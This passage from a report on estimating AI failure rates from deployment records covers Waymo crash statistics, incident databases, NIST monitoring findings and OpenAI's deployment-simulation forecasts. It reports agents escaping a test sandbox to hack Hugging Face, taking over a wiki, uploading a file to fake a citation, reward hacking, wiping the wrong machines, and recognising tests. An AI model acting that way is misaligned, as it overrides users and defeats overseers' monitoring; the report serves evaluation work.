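The mileage needed also depends on the size of the improvement. An 82% reduction in injuries takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than the 161 million Kalra and Paddock estimated for a 20% reduction.

Waymo ran this analysis on its own cars, although it publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, separately studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, close to the company's own figure. They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

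IIHS could calculate these rates only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The researchers also had to filter the crash reports. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on were serious enough for a typical driver to have told the police. Counting all of them would have made the driverless cars look much worse than human drivers, who leave about half of their crashes unreported.

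The comparison also holds only for the conditions in the record. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cities where Waymo operates get hardly any snow. The company adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive but can't adjust for the time of day, because it has no hourly figures for human driving.

### What software changes do to the record

Waymo changed its software many times during those 271 million miles, and most of its safety analysis pools all the releases. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would leave too few for each release, and that safety researchers have long pooled different versions of a technology, or even different manufacturers' products. Pooling is a reasonable way to assess whether the service has reduced injuries so far. It is a weaker basis for judging the next release, and Waymo evaluates each release separately with a set of tests before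 it goes out.

A pooled average can easily hide a bad release. Suppose one release drove 5 million of Waymo's miles and had twice as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. It would have had about 38 such crashes, compared with 3 or 4 at Waymo's average rate. Yet Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 79%.

Looking at the release by itself would reveal the problem quickly. Human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes over 5 million miles, so 38 would stand out. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could detect a large increase in injuries within weeks, though only after people had been hurt. Human drivers would cause about 0.05 deaths over the same distance, so zero deaths would be almost no evidence about the rate of fatal crashes.

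Zhao and colleagues argue that safety claims should not avoid the problem by extending a trend of past improvement, although doing so is useful for planning. One such trend is how often human test drivers had to take over, which companies have published and which often falls over time. Littlewood and Strigini explain that any fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault could be.

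### Heavy traffic and frontier AI

Frontier models accumulate uses much faster than cars accumulate miles. If the chat service handles 10 million conversations on its first day and a reliable automatic check finds no case of a given failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3 in 10 million conversations. For common failures that a program can recognise, such as answers in the wrong language, a developer can have a very good estimate of the rate within days of a release.

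But even that low limit allows three failures a day, or about 1,100 a year. That rate would be excellent if the failures were answers in the wrong language but terrible if they were usable instructions for a weapon, so a standard has to set the acceptable rate according to how harmful the failure is and how much the system is used. Showing that a catastrophic failure is rare enough requires extrapolating beyond anything in the record.

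For many failures, the limit depends on how many answers are checked rather than how many the service gives. If experts have to read the answers to find mistakes, and they find none in a random 10,000 of the day's 10 million, that supports a limit of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the service could still be giving 3,000 wrong answers a day. The limit is also an average across all conversations, so the failure rate on a particular topic could be higher. If one conversation in 10,000 is about medicine doses, the day's traffic contains only 1,000 of them. Even if experts check every one and find no mistakes, the limit for that topic is about 3 in 1,000.

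Independence is a bigger difficulty. Few drivers search for the exact manoeuvre that will make a Waymo crash, but people do search for prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Once somebody posts one online, thousands of others may use it the next day. The failure rate can then jump from nearly zero to something substantial, although the model hasn't changed.

Ordinary users adapt as well. They learn which tasks a model does well, begin to trust it with harder ones and stop checking its work. The tasks then become riskier, and people notice fewer of the failures. Evaluators can also easily count too many uses when they test agents. Counting whole jobs is usually better than counting steps, because a misunderstanding at the start of a job can affect every later step, so 1,000 steps in one job are not 1,000 independent tests.

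A reliability claim based on heavy traffic, such as "no detected failures in 10 million conversations", should also include the system version, the kind of use and the method used to look for failures.

### When an old version's record can count

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software, and EN 50129, a standard for railway signalling, include "proven in use" arguments, as Zhao and colleagues note. In these arguments, a manufacturer can use a component's operating history as evidence that it is reliable enough for a safety function. The history has to belong to a specific configuration of the component, so years of sales under the same product name are not enough.

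IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at its strictest safety level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. It also lists good development practices for each safety level, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that its users still could not agree on what reliability claims those practices justified.

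For software, the strictest position is that only evidence from the same version counts towards a reliability claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to writing structured arguments that a system is safe, takes this view of tests that support such a claim. Under that rule, none of a frontier model's earlier record would count after an update. This seems right for a retrained model, whose behaviour may change on any input, but too strict when a developer has only changed the colour of a button in the interface.

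Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise that uses the old version's record to support a prior belief about the new version instead of counting it as a test of the new version. Suppose the record makes assessors 95% confident that the old model fails on at most 1 claim in 100,000, and they are 90% confident that the update has not made it worse. Their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to at most 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the new model meets the same rate. The office would then need about 13,400 failure-free uses of the new model to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the assessors are only 50% confident that the update did no harm, the office would need about 34,900, and the old record saves no testing.

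Justifying the 90% is the difficult part. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software were, and the problem is no easier with frontier models. A developer can get direct evidence by running the new model on the old one's traffic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work on driverless cars that uses operating data from before a change to strengthen claims when there is little data from after it. That work still requires an assumption about how the change affected safety.

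The benefits office has a simpler option if its supplier lets it keep one version of the model. It can keep that version, the instructions and the types of claim unchanged, and check a random sample of decisions every month. After a year, it would have something close to a proven-in-use record for that job. By then, however, the model would be ageing and the supplier may want to withdraw it.

A developer who keeps a safety filter but replaces the model behind it would have to measure the filter's miss rate again rather than rely on its earlier record. Zhao and colleagues point out that when a car's driving software changes, the failures that its safety subsystem has to catch change as well. Similarly, a filter that caught 99% of the old model's dangerous answers may catch a different share of the new model's, because the new model may word its answers differently or give dangerous advice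 that the old one couldn't give.

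## What records frontier AI systems leave and who can see them

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of uses, the number of failures and the version of the system that produced them. Frontier AI systems leave plenty of records that could supply this information, but the records are split among several organisations, and outsiders can see very little of them.

| Record | Who usually holds it | How long one model version adds to it |
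|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | The developer, or the business that runs the service | Until the developer replaces the version, often within months |
| Agent action logs | The developer or customer, with traces on any website the agent used | The same |
| User complaints | Support staff at the developer or customer | The same, though some complaints arrive later |
| Incident reports | The developer and whoever receives the report | Reports may appear long after the version has gone |
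| Public incident databases | Research groups and international bodies | No fixed period |
| Internal use before release | The developer alone | From the first working version until release |

### Conversations, actions and complaints

A conversation log contains the user's messages and the model's replies. It is the best evidence of what people ask, but it usually leaves out what they did with the answer and whether the answer was right. The reason for a question can also be unclear. A question about a lethal dose, for example, could come from a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report, mentions unclear intent as a limit of Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations with its models.

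An agent's action log lists the commands it ran, the files it changed and the pages it opened, sometimes with the reasoning it wrote along the way. Evaluators need these steps because an agent can make a serious mistake and still produce a correct result. The Associated Press quotes the researcher Sayash Kapoor as saying that a check of only the final flight booking could pass an agent that made a huge mistake on the way.

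The steps an AI system takes may be spread over the developer's servers, a customer's computers and other companies' websites, which makes a complete log hard to assemble. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of it. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. That history can show what the agents posted, but their instructions would be in OpenAI's logs.

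Complaints cover only the failures that people notice and report. One expert told NIST that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The people affected may also not be users. The Associated Press mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and an officer who receives such a tip can't report it through a user feedback button.

### Internal use before release

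Before developers sell a new model, they run their own tests on it and often use it in their own work. This gives them the first record of that exact version, but the conditions can differ greatly from a customer's.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off their safety filters. The models escaped from an isolated test environment and searched for the test answers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task, a lot of time and a large allowance of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working on a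 problem.

The failure rate from such a test doesn't apply to customer use, but the incident is strong evidence of what the models could do.

### Incident reports and databases

An incident report describes one event and, ideally, its causes. In September 2026, OpenAI set out its approach in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Misalignment here means a model acting against the intentions of its developer or user. Employees can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to investigate. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI prioritises new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions. These priorities are sensible for learning from incidents, but a common failure with a familiar cause may never appear in the reports.

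Public databases depend heavily on the news. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). According to its AI-generated summary, agents breached Hugging Face and another company, although "no agents left OpenAI's network". No direct harm had occurred yet, according to the entry. This is hard to reconcile with KQED's account, in which the models reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. Such an entry can help a researcher find the original accounts but can't replace them. The Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology run similar databases, but each has its own inclusion criteria, so their totals aren't comparable.

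METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller and more detailed collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a case in which an agent had erased its logs would have been much less likely to enter the collection. METR also can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

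### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

Of METR's 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are reports that accompany its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more cases in enough detail for METR to include them, so the counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

The number of reports depends on four things:

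reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those reported

Suppose two developers each have agents that carry out 2 million jobs:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures | 200 | 2,000 |
| Noticed | 50%, or 100 | 5%, or 100 |
| Reported | 20%, or 20 | 2%, or 2 |

Developer B's agents could fail ten times as often as Developer A's while B publishes a tenth as many failure reports. Readers need to know how many jobs each developer's agents ran to calculate the rate of reported failures, and even that rate would make B look safer. To estimate the real failure rate, somebody would have to check a random sample of jobs, including those in which nobody had noticed a problem.

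One of OpenAI's six reports concerns an unreleased model that inserted unrelated instructions into the summaries it wrote for itself to continue long tasks. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, which would be 2.7% of the total if the model had written 1,000 summaries but fewer than three in a million if it had written 10 million. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI warned readers not to treat the reports as evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

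### What NIST learned about monitoring

Rao and colleagues set out to find what stops organisations from monitoring AI systems after release. Between April and May 2025, CAISI held one workshop for 33 federal staff, another for 26 outside experts and a third with 157 people through NIST's AI consortium. In all, about 200 outside experts took part. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted extracts from the papers in the same way. They ended up with six categories of monitoring:

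- Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its servers and other infrastructure.
- Human factors monitoring looks at how people interact with the system and at the quality of what they get.
- Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse.
- Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and other rules.
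- Large-scale impacts monitoring looks for wide effects on people's wellbeing.

Poor information sharing is a problem in all six. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the businesses that deploy it pass that information on, and those businesses have little incentive to report incidents. Some participants didn't know where to report strange model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The papers also noted that there was no central body to receive reports.

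Another problem is drift, a change over time in the cases a system receives or in how well it handles them. Suppose the benefits office starts receiving claims under a new law, and its model gets many of them wrong. The office may find out only when claimants win appeals months later. Until then, the log will show a normal number of claims and decisions. Rao and colleagues found that correct answers for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable, and that organisations struggle to decide how large a change should trigger a review.

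Methods are also missing. Participants wanted standards for monitoring and guidance on what to do after finding an anomaly. They had trouble with field studies, which measure a system where people use it. One participant complained that approval can take months even for studies exempt from human-subjects rules. At that pace, a developer could replace the model before the study begins.

Human factors had the longest list of specific problems. One is that organisations know little about who their users are, even though the same answer may be harmless to a doctor and dangerous to a child. Human factors came up more among participants than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

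The report is a good catalogue of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common or serious each difficulty is. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026. A new round of workshops might well focus more on agents that leave their test environments.

### Why outsiders see so little

Conversation logs can contain medical histories, passwords and business plans. Rao and colleagues cite research that found developers may not be legally allowed to share personal data in activity logs without consent. Removing names may not make the logs anonymous, because the time and details of an agent's actions can identify its user. Some conversations are available in public collections such as WildChat.

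Promises to business customers can also prevent AI companies from sharing records. A study that leaves out business traffic may miss many of the cases in which an agent can change a company's files or message its clients. Businesses may not have complete records either, since some employees use AI through personal accounts.

A downloadable model may have no central log, because people can run it on their own computers without sending anything back to the developer. They can also keep using a version for years, because the developer can't withdraw copies they already have. A downloadable model could therefore have a longer deployment history than a chat service, but nobody would be able to collect it.

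According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's risk assessments draw on monitoring after release and, where relevant, on investigations of serious incidents. Outsiders can read an assessment if OpenAI publishes it, but without access to the underlying records, they can't check whether those records support its conclusions.

### Agreements that give evaluators more access

CAISI's agreements with developers are one attempt to improve access. NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The agreements cover testing before and after release, including work in classified settings. The announcement mentions information-sharing but not access to usage logs, which evaluators would need to count the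 failures customers encounter.

The results may not reach the public either, since the administration asked CAISI in June to stop issuing public reports. But NIST has since announced an assessment of GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt may not be complete.

CAISI is also looking for ways to analyse data that it isn't allowed to see. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software called PySyft. Software of this kind can let an evaluator analyse data that stays on the owner's computers. The evaluator sends a program to run on the data, the owner approves it, and only the result comes back. For example, an evaluator could count how often a model refused medical questions without reading anyone's conversation.

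This would solve much of the privacy problem but leave other problems. The evaluator would have to trust the owner to supply complete logs, and would struggle to investigate an odd result without seeing the conversations behind it. The agreement is for research and doesn't oblige any developer to open its logs.

As customers, government agencies can collect some records themselves. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI will help the General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for federal agencies, develop tools to measure how well systems perform after deployment. An agency can decide what to log before it starts using a model, which is easier than asking for logs afterwards.

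Outside auditors might supply another missing number, the share of failures that a developer's monitoring catches, which would make the developer's incident counts much more informative. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 under which developers of frontier models should have an independent auditor check their internal controls. But the accord creates no legal duty, and the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them.

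### What the law requires developers to report

California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to KQED, it requires the largest developers to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", but not to tell the public. KQED reports that the duty applies only to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore had no duty under this law to report the attack.

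A code of practice for general-purpose AI accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the code, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The takeover of the German wiki doesn't clearly fall into either category. OpenAI knew about it but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters, and later said it hadn't considered the takeover a security incident.

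Both sets of rules focus on severe outcomes, which keeps the number of reports manageable but leaves out many near misses that would help evaluators design tests before somebody gets hurt. For now, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to publish these near misses. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

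### Turning an incident into a test

In one of OpenAI's six reports, someone asked an unreleased model for the names and ID numbers of all lakes larger than 5 million square metres. According to IT-Online, the agent found the correct answer with a short computer program, but its instructions called for a citation from a web browser. It uploaded a file to the internet without asking, so that it could cite it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 25 May 2026.

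The Indian Express gives a different account of what seems to be the same case. It says that OpenAI was testing the model's ability to cite public data in October 2025, and that the model uploaded the file to cheat because it couldn't find the information it needed. If both accounts describe the same event, about seven months passed before anyone discovered it, which is longer than some model versions stay on the market.

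The two accounts would lead to different tests. An evaluator who relied on IT-Online would give the model a question that it can answer but can't cite. One who relied on The Indian Express would give it a question whose answer it can't find. The first test measures whether an agent will publish files to satisfy a formatting rule, and the second whether it will invent evidence. To choose between them, the evaluator would need a report that contains:

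- the exact instructions, including any rule about uploading files
- the model version, its settings and any limits on time or tokens
- the tools it could use and the websites it could reach
- every action in order, with the model's written reasoning if the developer kept it
- what the agent should have done instead, such as giving the answer and explaining that it had no web page to cite
- how staff found the case, how many times the model attempted the task and how often it uploaded a file

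The tools and the reasoning are especially important for agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code.

With these details, an evaluator could rebuild the task in a closed environment with an imitation file-sharing site. They could run it 500 times with the demand for a citation and 500 times without, using different questions so that the model can't repeat one answer. If the agent uploaded files in 30 of the first 500 runs and none of the second 500, the demand for a citation would be a very likely cause. Further runs could test whether an explicit ban on uploads prevents the behaviour.

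The result would be a 6% upload rate for questions of this kind. To estimate the number of uploads in a month of ordinary use, the evaluator would also need to know how often people ask for citations that an agent can't provide, which has to come from the conversation logs.

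## Testing a new model on an earlier model's traffic

A developer can test an unreleased model on logged conversations that people had with its current model. It cuts each conversation off just before a reply and has the new model write that reply instead. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will fail in use. After release, the developer can compare the forecast with the failure rate in real conversations.

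OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tests it on four releases in the company's GPT-5 series. The results partly answer the question CAISI's researchers asked about how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards.

### The five steps

Call the deployed model Y and the candidate for release X.

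1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest. The part it keeps is called a prefix.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real service. The notation X → Y stands for the replies that X writes to prefixes from Y.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the developer's list.
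4. The developer fixes a grading procedure for each category of failure, c. In this study, the procedure is a set of instructions to another AI model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast, r_c(X → Y).
5. If the developer releases X, it runs the same graders on X's real conversations. This gives the real rate, r_c(X), to compare with the forecast.

For harassment, GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2 gave a forecast of 36.5 flagged replies per 100,000. After release, the graders flagged 63.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues measure such errors by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, which gives 1.7× here.

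Deployment simulation stops after one reply, so the developer doesn't have to guess what the user would have written next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the graders judge only the last reply, so both the forecast and the later check could miss a harm that builds up over many messages.

### How the researchers set up the test

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The results therefore cover ordinary personal chat, and a company that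 builds a product on the same model can't assume they apply to its customers.

The graders looked for 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover misaligned behaviour, such as when the model claims to have finished work it hasn't done.

The researchers compared their forecast with two simpler methods, since a forecast is useful only if it beats them. One assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as the last one. The other uses "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already reports results on these prompts when it releases a model, but the prompts cover only nine of the disallowed-content categories.

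The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The main results use the April forecasts. The March forecasts did not do significantly better than either simpler method.

### Forecasting the direction of change

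The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Among failures whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, deployment simulation got the direction right 84% of the time across all categories. In the categories that challenging prompts also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts.

Those two percentages come from only 13 cases. Deployment simulation was right in 12 of them and challenging prompts in seven. Three of the six errors from challenging prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe answer on the test set, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and challenging prompts in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16. The simulation is probably the better guide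 to the direction of a change, but the evidence for how much better is weak.

### Forecasting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, with a median error of 1.5×, across 60 comparisons from three releases. Some failures are hundreds of times more common than others in every model, so last year's rates would also correlate well with this year's. A harder test is whether the forecast predicts the new rate more accurately than the previous rate does.

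For GPT-5.4, it did so in 11 of 20 categories. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
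| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row of the table. False claims about tools more than tripled, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. A forecast based on the previous rate would have missed the increase. But for the last three failures, the previous rate was closer to the actual rate than the simulation's forecast.

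To combine the categories, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. If the graders flag K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score per reply is:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

On average, the simulation did slightly worse than the previous rate. A test of whether it did better gave a p-value of 0.66, so the study provides no evidence of an overall gain. Against challenging prompts, the simulation did better in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this result as confirmed because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

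Another correction shows how fragile such an average can be. Somebody had typed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The simulation did better on average than the previous rate until this error was fixed, and then it did worse.

The result also depends on the choice of score, and this one gives far more weight to common failures than to rare ones. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 4.6, but this 3.5× error hardly moved the average. A regulator would probably care more about that error than about a small one in a common category. A standard would have to set the score in advance, because a developer who chose it afterwards could pick the one that made its results look best.

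The simulation's forecast was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes are the most important ones to forecast. But a developer with 20 forecasts before release would not know which categories will change, or therefore which forecasts to believe. Picking the categories afterwards also favours the simulation, because the previous rate is then wrong by at least 1.5× in every category picked.

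### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator and acted as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the designers intended.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it had become three times as common. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

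The best evidence for the audit in step 3 also comes from calculator hacking. When the researchers applied the audit to a simulation of GPT-5.1, it detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have found it before release. The test was retrospective and covered a single, fairly common behaviour.

The same kind of audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000, and almost certainly at least ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared ten times or more. If so, GPT-5.4 probably had no new misbehaviour more common than one reply in 35,000. However, one success with calculator hacking is not much support for that assumption.

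### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic after release (5.4 → 5.4). Apart from chance, any difference between the rate in that simulation and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the environment, since the model and the traffic are the same. The difference between that simulation and the original forecast, which ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's traffic (5.4 → 5.2), comes from the change in traffic.

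Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the simulation on the model's own traffic gives 20, and the forecast from the old traffic is 30. The environment error lowers the estimate by a factor of 2 and the traffic error raises it by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is off by a factor of only 1.3. A forecast can therefore be good because two errors happen to partly cancel.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main fault was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its own software, even though it can't stop its users from changing their habits.

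A developer can also measure the environment error before release by running the old model on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI also began comparing one simulation with another rather than with real traffic. The forecast change between two models is still right if the software halves the measured rate for both, but it will be wrong if the software affects them differently.

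Traffic also changes while a model is in service. For a typical category, the real failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI replaced the model. OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the model, so users' messages may not explain all of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from a long period and concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better.

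### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would look better in the evaluation than it does in deployment. Prefixes from real conversations should contain fewer signs of a test than questions written for one.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. First, they gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will check its work is metagaming, even if it never considers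 whether the work is real.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6× of the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | within 2.6× of the real rate | 0.84–76% |

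The separate copy recognised traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first measure shows what a model can work out when asked, but it doesn't show that the model noticed anything while doing the task. OpenAI also notes that many of its existing tests use real conversations and don't have this problem, so the contrast with traditional tests is less general than it looks. The advantage comes from using real prefixes, which a developer can do without simulating a whole deployment.

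The other two measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. In one test scenario, OpenAI found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of an early version's attempts to 2.7% after further training, while bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

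### Simulated tools for coding agents

Deployment simulation is harder for coding agents because a developer can rarely rebuild all the files and computer systems the agents worked with. Running an untested model on the live files and systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used another AI model to make up the tools' responses. They gave this simulator four aids:

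- the record of what happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and the responses to them
- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared each task's real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tool responses, so a stronger judge might have identified more of the simulations.

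OpenAI has since used this method for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 0.01% of simulated tasks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next release, the simulation predicted an increase. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. In one real case, a user allowed the agent to delete three virtual machines, but the agent couldn't find them and wiped three others without asking.

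OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for 54,218 simulated tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness might. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information in its reasoning.

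The early finding that simulated conversations look real may not hold for newer models working with simulated tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation, and that models are getting better at noticing them. It also reports the surprising result that models that reason a lot about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluation awareness can thus make a model look worse than it is, so evaluators can't correct for it by assuming that every test overstates how well a model behaves.

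### Forecasts from public conversations

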